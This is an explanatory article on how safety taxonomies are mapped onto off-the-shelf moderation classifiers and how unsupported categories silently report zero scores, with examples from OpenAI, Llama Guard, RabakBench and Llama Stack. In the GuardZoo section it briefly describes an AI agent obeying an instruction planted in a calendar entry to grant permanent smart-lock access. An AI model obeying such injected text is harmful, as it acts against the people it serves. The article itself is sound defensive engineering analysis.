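# Hidden coverage gaps when safety taxonomies are mapped onto off-the-shelf classifiers

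## Safety categories, classifiers and the software that joins them

A safety monitor is software that screens text or images for harmful material. Social platforms run monitors over posts and comments, and chatbot companies run them over users' prompts and the model's answers. Most monitors use a classifier, a model that scores or labels content by kind of harm. Few teams train their own classifier, so most take one "off the shelf", meaning as its maker supplied it, and build the rest of the monitor around it.

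The team that owns the monitor records what it counts as harm in a safety taxonomy, a list of kinds of harm, such as hate, self-harm or fraud, with a definition of each. The definitions matter as much as the names. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to its screening service for developers, classes hateful abuse of a religious group as hate but hateful abuse of chess players as harassment. The team then turns the taxonomy into a category schema, the fixed list of categories for which the monitor reports a result. The schema is a data format, like a form with one box per category, and every message that passes through the monitor gets a copy.

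### The path of one message

When a message arrives, the monitor passes it to the classifier, which returns results under names its maker chose. Those names rarely match the schema, so a piece of code called the adapter converts the results into the monitor's format. The adapter uses a category mapping, a table that pairs classifier outputs with schema categories, to write a score for every schema category. The monitor then compares each score with a threshold and flags the message if the score meets or exceeds it. It may block a flagged message, send it to a human reviewer or only log the flag. Reports and dashboards add up the results over days and weeks for people who never see the messages.

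OpenAI publishes a complete classifier response for a single frame from a war film. The response contains 13 category scores between 0 and 1. Violence scores 0.86, graphic violence scores 0.38, and the other eleven categories score below 0.003. The response also has a yes-or-no flag for each category, of which only violence is positive, and an overall flag, which is also positive. Each score is the model's confidence that the image belongs in the category, not a measure of how severe the violence is. OpenAI suggests using the overall flag for a first decision and the category scores for logging, audit trails and review queues.

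Mozilla.ai's software library any-guardrail includes an adapter for this service. According to its reference page, *OpenAI Moderation*, the adapter uses the highest of the 13 scores as the overall score. It marks content as not valid if OpenAI flagged it or if the highest score exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. It would mark a text message with the same scores as the war film as not valid, with an overall score of 0.86. The adapter also passes on the full breakdown by category, so a developer can see which kind of harm triggered the verdict.

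### Recall and false alarms

A monitor can fail by letting harmful content through or by flagging harmless content. To measure both failures, someone has to label a sample of messages by hand and compare the labels with the monitor's flags. The counts below are for an invented sample of 1,000 messages.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

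Recall is the share of harmful items that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{80}{100} = 80\%, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{45}{900} = 5\%$$

The miss rate is one minus recall, here 20%. Although the false-alarm rate is only 5%, 45 of the 125 flags, more than a third, are wrong because harmless messages are much more common than harmful ones.

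Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Suppose a lower threshold flags ten more of the harmful messages and 90 more of the harmless ones. Recall rises to 90%, the false-alarm rate triples to 15%, and most flags are now mistakes. Off-the-shelf models differ widely in how they balance the two errors. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in *TRACE*, a benchmark for safety classifiers, and found that Google's ShieldGemma and Meta's Llama Guard 2 caught much of the unsafe content but also frequently marked safe content as unsafe.

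### Four kinds of off-the-shelf classifier

For the design of an adapter, the most useful way to sort classifiers is by what comes out of them.

Toxicity models with fixed outputs are the oldest kind of classifier still in wide use. A typical example is Detoxify, an open-source library that Laura Hanu built at the company Unitary. The model card for one of its models, *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, lists seven scores for harmful language: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscene, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit. These categories come from the training data, a set of online comments from a public competition in 2019. Up to ten annotators rated each comment for toxicity, defined as being rude, disrespectful or unreasonable in a way that might make a reader leave the discussion. A developer who wants an eighth score has to find labelled examples and train the model further. Unitary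 warns that comments with swear words are likely to score as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent.

Perspective API, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, belongs to the same family. It has scored comments since 2017 for toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, threat, identity attack and profanity. It is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December as the last day of service and rules out direct help with migration. Any team that still depends on Perspective therefore has to choose a new classifier this month and write a new category mapping for it.

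Commercial moderation services also return a fixed set of scores, usually over a broader list of harms. OpenAI's has the 13 categories described above, including one for advice on illicit acts. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety has four: hate and fairness, sexual, violence, and self-harm. Microsoft rates text in each category from 0 to 7 by the severity of the consequences of showing it, whereas OpenAI's scores represent confidence. An adapter could divide a severity of 4 by 7 and get 0.57, which could be mistaken for an OpenAI confidence score. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind its service and warns that policies built on the category scores may need recalibration.

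Guard models are newer. They are language models trained to judge whether a prompt or a response is unsafe. They write their verdict as text, and many also name the category. Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard in 2025. It answers with one of three levels (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category from a list of nine, so it labels the prompt "How can I make a bomb?" unsafe and violent. Meta's Llama Guard 4, also from 2025, answers safe or unsafe and lists the violated categories if the content is unsafe, according to NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model*, released in June 2026, gives separate verdicts on the user's prompt and the chatbot's response, and lists the violated categories on request. In NVIDIA's sample, a user asks how to steal money and the chatbot explains how. The model judges both the prompt and the response unsafe and lists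 the categories "Illegal Activity" and "Fraud/Deception".

A schema built around scores needs numbers, which a list of violated categories doesn't provide. The any-guardrail adapter for Llama Guard 3, described in *Llama Guard*, passes on the codes of the violated categories, or an empty list when the verdict is safe, and leaves the score blank. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue entry for the same model, describes a way to get a score. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it might write next, so a developer can treat the probability of the verdict's first piece as the probability of "unsafe" and apply a threshold. This gives one score for the whole verdict, without separate scores for categories such as hate or fraud.

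Other guard models return only safe or unsafe, even when they work from a detailed taxonomy. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes a model from November 2025 whose standard prompt lists 22 categories, from violence to immoral or unethical content. The model returns two judgements, whether the prompt is harmful and whether the response is harmful. In a slower mode it first writes out its reasoning, which may mention a category, but the final verdict does not include it. The matching adapter page, *Nemotron Content Safety*, accordingly lists two yes-or-no signals and no score. IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1, according to Ollama's *Granite Guardian 4.1*, checks content against a stated criterion and can give a quick yes or no. *UniGuard* (2026), a paper from October, presents a small research guard model with two labels. Its evaluation also reduces the labels of rival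 models to safe and unsafe so that all of them can be compared, but the original category cannot be recovered from the label "unsafe".

### Why teams put their own schema on someone else's classifier

The plainest reason is price, since OpenAI charges nothing for its moderation service and Perspective has always been free. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective and asked why it had become so widely used. Besides the price, they point to its speed (about a tenth of a second per request), the convenience of a single score for a single sentence, and Google's reputation. Once well-known benchmarks and earlier studies relied on Perspective, later researchers used it to keep their results comparable, whether or not it was the best tool.

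Their review also shows how easily researchers use a classifier outside its documented purpose. In 140 of the papers, researchers used Perspective to measure online discourse, filter training data for language models or grade the models' output. Hartmann and colleagues found studies that set out to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models but used the toxicity score without acknowledging the mismatch. These studies gave an existing output a new category name, which is what a category mapping does in software.

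A second reason is the shortage of labelled examples. Hartmann and colleagues put Perspective's training data at 38 million records. Among guard models, Wu and colleagues list 1.19 million training items for Qwen3Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, a 2026 model also from Alibaba. Some guard models used far fewer, such as ShieldGemma with 10,500 and the first Llama Guard with about 14,000. Even ten thousand examples can be hard for a medium-sized company to collect, because they have to include enough harmful ones of every kind, and a new service has hardly any record of, say, attempted fraud by its own users. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) explains that the company combines real-world data stripped of identifying details, expert annotation and synthetic examples for its own model, which most teams that need a monitor are not set up to do.

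Common interfaces have made classifiers even easier to reuse. *Introducing any-guardrail*, Mozilla.ai's announcement of its library, says that nearly every guard model needs its own code to prepare the input and read the output. The library hides those differences, so a developer can replace one classifier with another by changing a name in the program. This makes models easier to compare, but it also means that the set of harms the classifier can detect can change while the rest of the monitor stays the same. The interface standardises the format of the results but does not specify which harms the classifier checks for. Mozilla.ai says that a single guard model usually covers only a subset of harms, and it lists a taxonomy that does not fit the deployment among the reasons people complain that guard models are ineffective.

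### An example monitor

The running example is an invented monitor. A company offers a general-purpose chat assistant and wants to screen what users write and what the assistant answers. Its trust-and-safety team chose a schema of eight categories: hate, harassment, sexual content, violence, self-harm, fraud, weapons, and unqualified medical advice. Its engineers picked a free toxicity model that runs on their own machines as the classifier. The model has five outputs: toxicity, insult, threat, identity attack, and sexually explicit. All five appear in Detoxify's list, so the choice is realistic.

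The arrangement works well for some messages. When a user writes a slur against a religious group, the identity-attack output rises to 0.91, the adapter copies that number into the box for hate, and the monitor flags the message. Another user asks the assistant for a polite email that pretends to be from a bank and requests the reader's password. The text contains no insult, threat or sexual language, so all five outputs stay close to zero, but the adapter still has to fill the box for fraud.

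The schema lists eight categories, but none of the classifier's five outputs covers self-harm, fraud, weapons or unqualified medical advice. If the adapter writes a zero for those four categories, a message never checked for fraud gets the same record as one that a working fraud detector has cleared.

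## Matching a list of harm categories to a classifier's outputs

Each row of a category mapping pairs a harm category with a classifier output, on the assumption that messages that fit the first definition also fit the second. Many of these assumptions are only partly true. Whether the monitor misses harm or raises false alarms depends on how the two definitions differ.

### Five relations between categories

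An output can mean the same as a schema category, be broader or narrower than it, or partly overlap with it. A schema category can also have no matching output. The table gives an example of each relation, using schema categories from the example monitor. The outputs come from Llama Guard 3, except in the last row, where the monitor's own toxicity model has no matching output.

| Relation | Schema category | Classifier output | Cost of the mapping |
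|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | Hate | Hate | None, if both definitions protect the same groups |
| Output broader | Fraud | Non-Violent Crimes | False alarms |
| Output narrower | Weapons | Indiscriminate Weapons | Recall |
| Partial overlap | Harassment | Defamation | Recall and false alarms |
| No counterpart | Unqualified medical advice | None | All recall |

Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 defines the outputs in the first four rows. Non-Violent Crimes covers fraud and scams, but also theft, arson, drug offences, hacking and the production of unlicensed firearms. If an adapter copies that output into the fraud category, it records a request for help with hacking as fraud. Indiscriminate Weapons is too narrow. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and high-yield explosives, so a question about making an unlicensed pistol falls outside it. The engineers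 could feed both outputs into the weapons category, which would capture the pistol question but also every scam. No combination of the two outputs isolates weapons, because Meta put gun crime and fraud under one label.

A little notation makes the costs exact. Let $S$ be the set of messages that belong in the schema category and $O$ the set that belongs under the classifier's output. Suppose that the classifier applies its own definition without a single error. For that category, the monitor then achieves

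$$\text{recall} = \frac{|S \cap O|}{|S|}, \qquad \text{number of false alarms} = |O \setminus S|$$

where $|S \cap O|$ counts the messages that fit both definitions and $|O \setminus S|$ counts those that fit only the output's definition. Say that 100 messages in a day ask for help with weapons and ten of them concern indiscriminate weapons. A perfect classifier for indiscriminate weapons gives the monitor a recall of 10% on weapons. Training the classifier harder on its own categories would not help, since by its own definition it was right to ignore the other 90 messages.

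When a classifier's output is broader than the harm category matched to it, the category includes wrong messages instead of missing relevant ones. For example, if fraud is matched to an output for all non-violent crimes, and 100 messages concern fraud while 150 concern other non-violent crimes, all 250 are labeled as fraud, 150 of them wrongly.

The monitor can be right to flag something even when it assigns the wrong category. If the adapter labels help with hacking as fraud, only the breakdown by category is wrong, because help with hacking is still harmful. The error is more serious when the classifier's broader output includes material that the team allows, such as news reports of violence, because the monitor then blocks something harmless.

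### RabakBench: thirteen classifiers and six harms

Researchers who compare classifiers have to build the same kind of mapping, and one group in Singapore published theirs in full. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan et al., 2025) presents RabakBench, a set of 5,364 test messages in Chinese, Malay, Tamil and Singlish, an English-based creole. Each message is labeled for six harms: hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm, and all other misconduct. Four of the harms have two levels of severity. For misconduct, the lower level is socially unacceptable conduct and the higher is illegal activity.

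To test 13 off-the-shelf classifiers on these messages, they compared each maker's official definitions with their own. These are some of the rows that resulted:

| Classifier | Output | RabakBench harm |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate | Insults or hate |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Violence | Violence or illegal misconduct |
| Llama Guard 3 | Violent Crimes | Violence and illegal misconduct |
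| Llama Guard 3 | Defamation | Insults |
| Llama Guard 3 | Specialized Advice, Privacy, Intellectual Property, Elections | None |
| Perspective API | Toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity | Insults |
| Perspective API | Identity attack | Hate |
| Perspective API | Threat | Violence |
| ShieldGemma | Dangerous Content | Misconduct, both levels |
| ShieldGemma | Harassment | Insults |
| ShieldGemma | Hate Speech | Hate |
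| ShieldGemma | Sexually Explicit Information | Sexual content, higher level only |

Azure's Violence output is a reasonable match for part of what RabakBench counts as illegal misconduct. Microsoft's definition of violence includes weapons, terrorism, stalking and damage to things as well as people. RabakBench limits violence to living beings and puts property damage under illegal misconduct, along with questions about where to buy illegal knives. But its other examples of illegal misconduct include hacking a shopping site and selling illegal pills, which Microsoft's definition doesn't cover. The table also joins violence and illegal misconduct with "or", and gives no rule for deciding which is present when Azure reports violence.

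The match between Defamation and insults is weaker. Meta defines defamation as statements that are verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation. A typical RabakBench insult is that someone is stupid or sings badly. A false accusation of theft might fit both definitions, but most insults contain no claim that anyone could check. Llama Guard 3 caught almost none of them in the tests.

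The mapping uses six Perspective outputs, but they cover only three of the six harms because four of them are matched to insults. Sexual content, self-harm and misconduct have no matching output. The mapping itself creates the gap for sexual content, because Chua and colleagues leave out the "Sexually explicit" score listed in Perspective API's public introduction to the service, *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. They may have had a reason, but the score's experimental status is not a convincing one. The *perspective package* documentation, written for users of the R programming language, classes the score as experimental and less thoroughly tested, but it classes identity attack, insult, profanity and threat the same way, and the mapping includes all four.

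ShieldGemma's four policies cover four harms but not violence or self-harm. This mapping is also a judgement, since another team might have read "Dangerous Content" as including violence, which would have made one of the two gaps a partial match. Chua and colleagues made a bolder decision for Qwen3Guard when they counted its category "Unethical Acts" as covering all three of discriminatory remarks, insults and socially unacceptable conduct.

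Chua and colleagues acknowledge that aligning the categories is "inherently non-trivial" because they differ in definition, detail and scope, and they tell readers to expect some imprecision. For their main results, they therefore count only whether a classifier flagged a message under any mapped category, a measure they describe as coarser but more robust. This is a sensible way to compare classifiers, but it is less useful to a team that wants to know whether its monitor can detect fraud.

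Such judgements can conflict even within one paper. In *LIONGUARD 2*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), a team that overlaps with the first, mapped public test sets as well as classifiers to the same six harms. They again assigned Llama Guard's Defamation category to insults, but they assigned "Libelous Words", a category in the test set SORRY-Bench, to misconduct. If Llama Guard correctly labelled a libellous message from that set as defamation, a category-by-category comparison would record a false alarm for insults and a miss for misconduct. This conflict does not affect the paper's SORRY-Bench scores, which distinguish only safe from unsafe.

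The matching is more likely to distort their category scores for another test set, BeaverTails. They assigned its "Hate Speech, Offensive Language" category to insults and its discrimination category to hate. A classifier that labels a racist message in the first category as "hate" therefore gets no credit unless the message also carries the discrimination label.

### Why similar names mislead

Classifiers that share a "hate" category can differ in which groups it covers. OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for its service, defines hate by race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability and caste. RabakBench bases its list on Singapore's constitution and employment guidelines, and includes age and marital status but not sexual orientation. Homophobic abuse is therefore hate under OpenAI's definitions but an insult in RabakBench, while abuse of old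 people is hate in RabakBench but harassment under OpenAI's definitions. Llama Guard's list includes sexual orientation and also serious disease, which is on neither of the other lists. The "hate" categories of these classifiers therefore overlap only partially, even though matching "hate" with "hate" looks like the safest row in any mapping.

The severity threshold affects what a category covers. An adapter that treats every score above zero on Azure's 0 to 7 scale as a detection would flag favourable descriptions of identity groups and statements in their defence, because Microsoft places these at level 2 for hate. Prejudiced remarks begin at level 3. Microsoft also offers a shorter scale that merges neighbouring levels in pairs. Levels 2 and 3 both become 2, so no threshold on that scale can separate the level 2 content from the prejudiced remarks at level 3.

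Microsoft's example of level 3 self-harm content is a message from a bereaved person who admits to thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. A threshold of 4 would miss that message, which matters if the team created the category to find users in distress. So the same output can be broader than the schema category at one threshold and narrower at another.

A category may also cover depicting a harm, intending it or explaining how to do it, and its name rarely makes clear which. OpenAI divides self-harm into a general output for content that promotes or depicts it, an intent output for speakers who are harming themselves or intend to, and an instructions output. RabakBench divides self-harm by urgency, with suicidal thoughts at the lower level and actual or imminent attempts at the higher. Chua and colleagues matched OpenAI's intent output to the lower level and its instructions output to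 the higher. A message from someone who has just taken an overdose belongs at RabakBench's higher level, but it falls under intent by OpenAI's definition, so the mapping places it at the lower level. OpenAI's general output, which is mapped to both levels, might still catch it.

Violence has the same problem. OpenAI's violence output covers content that depicts death or injury, which includes an eyewitness account of a battle. Llama Guard's Violent Crimes output would exclude that account unless it approved of the killing, because the category covers only content that enables, encourages or endorses such crimes. Less obviously, Meta lists threats under Non-Violent Crimes, and RabakBench's mapping assigns that output only to illegal misconduct. If Llama Guard followed its definitions exactly, a threat to beat someone up would never be mapped to the violence category.

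Each row also holds only for certain types of input and certain languages, and a mapping that records only category names can't show these limits. OpenAI applies its self-harm and violence outputs to both text and images, but its hate, harassment and illicit acts outputs to text alone. A monitor can therefore have a good match for hate in written comments but none for hate in pictures. Meta documents support for eight languages in Llama Guard 3, which do not include Chinese, Malay or Tamil.

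### Relabelling instead of mapping: GuardZoo

Instead of translating old labels, researchers can label everything again. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* for GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 conversations that they assembled from nine safety datasets. The datasets used different names for similar violations, and some recorded only whether an item was safe. Mo and colleagues first joined categories that overlapped, such as "violence and physical harm" from one dataset and "violence, aiding and abetting" from another, which left 19 categories. They then merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, and ended with 15.

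Mo and colleagues relabelled the whole collection because they concluded that mapping old labels directly to new ones introduced mismatch and noise. Three language models, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, independently judged whether each conversation was safe and, if not, which of the 15 categories it violated. Where all three agreed on both questions, Mo and colleagues accepted the answer, which settled 20,133 conversations (62%). Human annotators decided the other 12,327 using the category definitions and standard examples.

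A table that converts each old label into one new label would have failed, partly because 35% of the unsafe conversations belong to two or more categories in the finished labels. In one such conversation, an AI agent opens a calendar entry that contains a planted instruction to give someone permanent access to a smart lock, and the agent obeys. GuardZoo labels this as a violation of agent safety, a cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour. The table would have produced at most one of these labels.

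Mo and colleagues do not report how often a direct mapping would have given the wrong answer. Human annotators reviewed the 38% of conversations on which three models disagreed, but all three models were working from the same 15 categories, so this figure does not estimate how often a mapping would fail. A single extra category from one model was enough to count as a disagreement. If anything, the figure suggests that a shared list does not by itself produce consistent labels. An error that all three models shared would have passed without human adjudication.

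Once categories are merged, splitting them again requires going back to the messages. GuardZoo has one category for physical harm, weapons and drugs, whereas the example monitor lists violence and weapons separately. None of GuardZoo's 15 categories is specific to fraud or to medical advice.

### The mapping for the example monitor

The example monitor's five outputs have the same names as outputs of Detoxify. Unitary trained Detoxify on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so Jigsaw's published wording for Perspective's outputs is a fair guide to what the names mean. Comparing that wording with the schema's eight categories gives the following mapping.

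| Schema category | Classifier output | Relation | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Identity attack | Match | Depends on which groups the schema protects |
| Harassment | Insult | Match | Persistent but polite harassment may escape |
| Sexual content | Sexually explicit | Match | Suggestive content may escape |
| Violence | Threat | Partial match | Misses violence that nobody threatens |
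| Self-harm | None | No counterpart | No detection by design |
| Fraud | None | No counterpart | No detection by design |
| Weapons | None | No counterpart | No detection by design |
| Unqualified medical advice | None | No counterpart | No detection by design |

The three matches are close but not exact. For hate, the *perspective package* documentation describes an identity attack as a negative or hateful comment that targets someone because of their identity, which is close enough to most definitions of hate for practical use. It describes an insult as an insulting, inflammatory or negative comment about a person or group. That covers most of what the team means by harassment, but not harassment without insults, such as a stalker sending someone 50 polite messages in a day.

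Violence is the row most likely to cause trouble because the classifier's threat score appears to cover it. The documentation defines a threat as an intention to inflict pain, injury or violence on a person or group. "I'll break your jaw" fits that definition, but an admiring account of a stabbing or a request for advice on how to hurt someone without leaving marks does not. If 40 of every 100 violent messages are threats, even perfect detection of threats gives a recall of 40% on violence. If an adapter simply copies the threat score into the box for violence, its output won't show that the other 60 messages aren't covered.

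The fifth output, toxicity, matches no single category. Adding it to harassment would catch some abuse that the insult output misses, but it would also flag harmless swearing, which tends to score as toxic. The engineers decide to use it only for the overall score.

Half of the schema therefore has no matching classifier output. When a classifier has no output that maps to one of RabakBench's harm categories, Chua and colleagues print a dash instead of a score for that category. The example monitor's format has no way to mark a missing output.

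## How an unsupported category comes to report zero

The example monitor keeps a record of each message, with a self-harm field that accepts only numbers. Later steps compare every score with a threshold and would stop with an error if one were missing. None of the toxicity model's outputs corresponds to self-harm, so the adapter has to supply its own number, and a programmer would naturally choose zero.

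### The code that supplies the zero

The adapter could be as short as this:

```
result = {}
for category in SCHEMA:               # eight categories
    result[category] = 0.0            # starting value

outputs = classifier.score(message)   # five outputs

for output, category in MAPPING:      # four rows
    result[category] = outputs[output]

return result
```

The first loop creates an entry for each of the eight categories and sets it to zero. The classifier then scores the message, and the second loop overwrites the zero for every category that has a row in the mapping. Only hate, harassment, sexual content and violence have one. The other four categories keep their initial zero, which the adapter returns as if it were a score.

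Suppose a user writes: "I can't do this any more. I'm going to end my life tonight." With invented but plausible scores, the record fills up like this:

| Schema category | Starting value | Final value | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.000 | 0.002 | No |
| Harassment | 0.000 | 0.011 | No |
| Sexual content | 0.000 | 0.001 | No |
| Violence | 0.000 | 0.070 | No |
| Self-harm | 0.000 | 0.000 | No |
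| Fraud | 0.000 | 0.000 | No |
| Weapons | 0.000 | 0.000 | No |
| Unqualified medical advice | 0.000 | 0.000 | No |

The monitor lets the message through without a flag. Self-harm has one of the lowest scores in the log record, because the four real measurements all came out slightly above zero.

This code runs without errors and would pass a test that checks for eight numbers between 0 and 1. In some programming languages, the zero appears even if nobody writes it. In Java, for example, a primitive numeric field defaults to 0 and a boolean field defaults to false.

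### Formats with no value for "unknown"

Widely used response formats also make adapters more likely to report zero for an unsupported category. OpenAI defines a moderation result as 13 true-or-false flags and 13 numeric scores. Neither type has a value for "not checked".

Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java, uses one format for several makers' classifiers. *Class Categories*, by Yousri, Gopinathan and Bazolo, gives the format 16 categories that are each true or false, and defines false as "indicating that the content does not belong to the category". By that definition, a category that a classifier never checked counts as a negative finding.

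Eleven of the 16 names match OpenAI's categories, and the other five match categories of the French company Mistral. Silicon Republic's *Mistral AI launches new API for content moderation* (2024) lists the nine categories that Mistral's service launched with in November 2024. None of them is specific to harassment, sexual content involving minors or graphic violence, yet the sample program in Spring AI's guide to Mistral moderation prints results for all three. Seven of the 14 categories it prints have no direct counterpart in Mistral's launch list, and they will always print as false unless Spring AI's adapter works them out from something else. The sample also leaves out health and "dangerous and criminal content", which Mistral does detect.

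A format can avoid this by letting an adapter leave categories out. Koog, a framework for building AI agents, has 18 categories that stay the same whichever classifier a developer uses. In the examples in Koog's *Content moderation*, a result from OpenAI has entries for the 13 categories that OpenAI reports and no entry, rather than a zero, for the other five, such as defamation and privacy. But the overall verdict is either harmful or not harmful, so a defamatory message that triggers none of the 13 gets "not harmful".

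### OpenAI's text-only categories

A zero can also come from the classifier's maker, as it does in OpenAI's service. Seven of the service's 13 categories support only text: harassment, harassment/threatening, hate, hate/threatening, illicit, illicit/violent and sexual/minors. If a developer sends only images, the model "will return a score of 0 for these unsupported categories", according to OpenAI's current guide. A photograph of a banner with a racial slur therefore gets a zero for hate if the user posts it without a caption. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected images of child sexual abuse to this model, and offers approved organisations a separate image classifier for them.

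Each response also has a `category_applied_input_types` field, which lists the input types each score applies to. OpenAI's published response for the war-film frame shows why this field matters. The table gives the response's 13 scores from highest to lowest.

| Category | Supported input | Score for the film frame |
|---|---|---|
| violence | Text and images | 0.86 |
| violence/graphic | Text and images | 0.38 |
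| harassment/threatening | Text only | 0.0022 |
| harassment | Text only | 0.0012 |
| self-harm | Text and images | 0.0011 |
| self-harm/intent | Text and images | 0.0006 |
| illicit | Text only | 0.0005 |
| illicit/violent | Text only | 0.0000004 |
| hate | Text only | 0.0000003 |
| hate/threatening | Text only | 0.0000002 |
| sexual | Text and images | 0.0000002 |
| sexual/minors | Text only | 0.0000002 |
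| self-harm/instructions | Text and images | 0.00000007 |

The input-type field contains "image" for the six categories that support images and an empty list for the other seven. Nobody could work out that division from the scores. Harassment/threatening, which the model doesn't support for images, scores higher than four of the six supported categories. The lowest score belongs to self-harm/instructions, which is supported.

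The seven text-only scores are also not zero, despite the guide's wording, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. The difference wouldn't change a decision at any ordinary threshold, but an adapter that checked for exact zeros to find unsupported categories would miss all seven in this response.

OpenAI's guide describes the input-type field as the types that a score applies to, but its June 2026 information sheet for developers describes it as the input types that "triggered" each category. Under the second description, an empty list could mean that the model checked the content and found nothing. The result for the film frame fits the guide's description better, because self-harm lists "image" despite a score of 0.0011 and a negative flag.

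Koog's published examples fit the other description. For a text message about something illicit, they list "text" for the two illicit categories and nothing for harassment, although OpenAI supports detecting harassment in text. These examples may be simplified, but a developer who relied on them would learn to ignore empty lists. It would be sensible to test the service with a few harmless texts and images to see what the field contains before relying on it.

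An adapter that copies only the scores discards the only part of the response that shows which categories were checked. The team can sometimes work this out later by looking up the seven categories in OpenAI's table, if the log records that the post was an image without text and which version of the model scored it. Without the version, they would have to guess, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model. If a future version checked images for hate, the same column would mix old zeros that mean "unsupported" with new zeros that mean "nothing found".

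Suppose a post combines the caption "Lovely day out" with a picture of the banner with the slur. The hate score applies only to the caption, so the field should list "text" for hate. An adapter that treats any non-empty list as proof of a check would record the whole post as checked for hate. To avoid this, it must store the result for each combination of category and input type.

### Llama Stack's adapter for Llama Guard

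Llama Stack, renamed OGX in 2026, is an open-source server that gives applications a common interface to many AI models. In August 2025, *feat: Add moderations create api* (slekkala1, 2025) added an interface modelled on OpenAI's moderation service but with Llama Guard as the classifier. The server rejected any result whose flags, scores or input types lacked one of OpenAI's 13 category names, but it accepted any values under those names.

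The adapter translated Llama Guard's category codes into OpenAI's names, mapping each of the 13 OpenAI categories to at least one Llama Guard category. Harassment has no real counterpart in Llama Guard 3, and Koog's comparison of the same two lists leaves it unmatched, but the adapter paired it with child sexual exploitation. The harassment flag in Llama Stack could therefore turn positive only when Llama Guard reported child sexual exploitation, and an ordinary abusive message would always come back as "harassment: false".

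Another row had the opposite effect because it paired OpenAI's self-harm/instructions category with two Llama Guard categories, self-harm and specialized advice. A response with unqualified medical or financial advice could therefore appear in the record as instructions for self-harm.

The adapter's starting values were stranger still. It set every flag to false and every score to 1.0, and replaced both only after an "unsafe" verdict that it could translate. These are the results for two of the categories:

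| Llama Guard's answer | Harassment | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | False, 1.0 | False, 1.0 |
| Unsafe: hate | False, 0.0 | True, 1.0 |
| Unsafe: child sexual exploitation | True, 1.0 | False, 0.0 |
| Unsafe: hate and an unknown code | False, 1.0 | False, 1.0 |

The 1.0 for safe messages was deliberate, since slekkala1 wrote a test that expects it in every category for harmless inputs, including a question about how vacuum cleaners are made. Perhaps the number was meant to express confidence in the flag, but in OpenAI's format a violence score of 1.0 means the highest confidence that the message is violent. A monitor that applied a threshold to the scores would therefore flag the vacuum-cleaner question for all 13 kinds of harm, even though the flags themselves mark it as safe.

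The last row of the table is the most worrying. When Llama Guard's answer contained a code that the adapter didn't recognise, the adapter logged a warning and returned the result for a safe message. The reason given in a code comment is that "we don't know what the invalid codes can map to". The adapter did this even if the answer also contained a code it recognised, so a message that Llama Guard had correctly flagged as hate could be reported as safe. The adapter also returned the safe result for an empty list of messages, and for a message that violated only categories the server's operator had excluded. It raised an error when Llama Guard's answer was neither "safe" nor "unsafe" with a code.

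One week later, *chore: Change moderations api response to Provider returned categories* (slekkala1, 2025) removed both the 13-category requirement and the mapping. slekkala1 gave compliance with the policies for Llama models as the reason, and accepted that the response would no longer be compatible with OpenAI's. Results then listed Llama Guard's own categories and no longer included harassment. The starting values and the treatment of unknown codes stayed the same.

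Few people can have used the first version, because Llama Stack's release notes list the new interface under version 0.2.18, which came out on 20 August, a week after the change. Llama Stack's *Safety 101 and the Moderations API* still calls the interface OpenAI-compatible. Developers who took that description literally might have kept a program that looks up "harassment" in each result. Such a program stops with an error unless its author wrote the lookup to return zero for a missing name. In that case, the default zero comes from the application instead of the adapter, so the adapter's maintainers can't see it.

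Llama Stack also contains an example of the safer choice. Prompt Guard, a model that detects attempts to manipulate a chatbot, did not provide moderation results in this format. Its code raises an error stating that the function is not implemented, so a developer who picks the wrong model finds out at the first request.

### Different events behind the same zero

By the time a score reaches the log, several quite different events can have produced the same number.

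| What happened | Example | Information that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier checked and found very little | A recipe, scored for hate | The mapping, the input type and the language |
| The classifier has no output for the category | Any message, scored for fraud by the example monitor | The mapping |
| The output doesn't support the input type | A picture of a hateful banner, sent to OpenAI | The input-type field |
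| The model doesn't support the language | A Tamil message, sent to Llama Guard 3 | The language and the model's documentation |
| The call failed | The classifier took too long to answer | The error message |
| Software rounded a small score | 0.0022, stored as 0.00 | The original score |

With an unsupported language, unlike an unsupported category, the classifier still runs and returns a verdict. The any-guardrail page *Llama Guard* lists the eight languages of Llama Guard 3 as English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. If a user writes in Tamil, the model still outputs "safe" or "unsafe", without a warning about the language. An adapter that converts "safe" into a zero then passes on a real measurement of unknown quality. The mapping can't reveal this problem because the category has a matching output.

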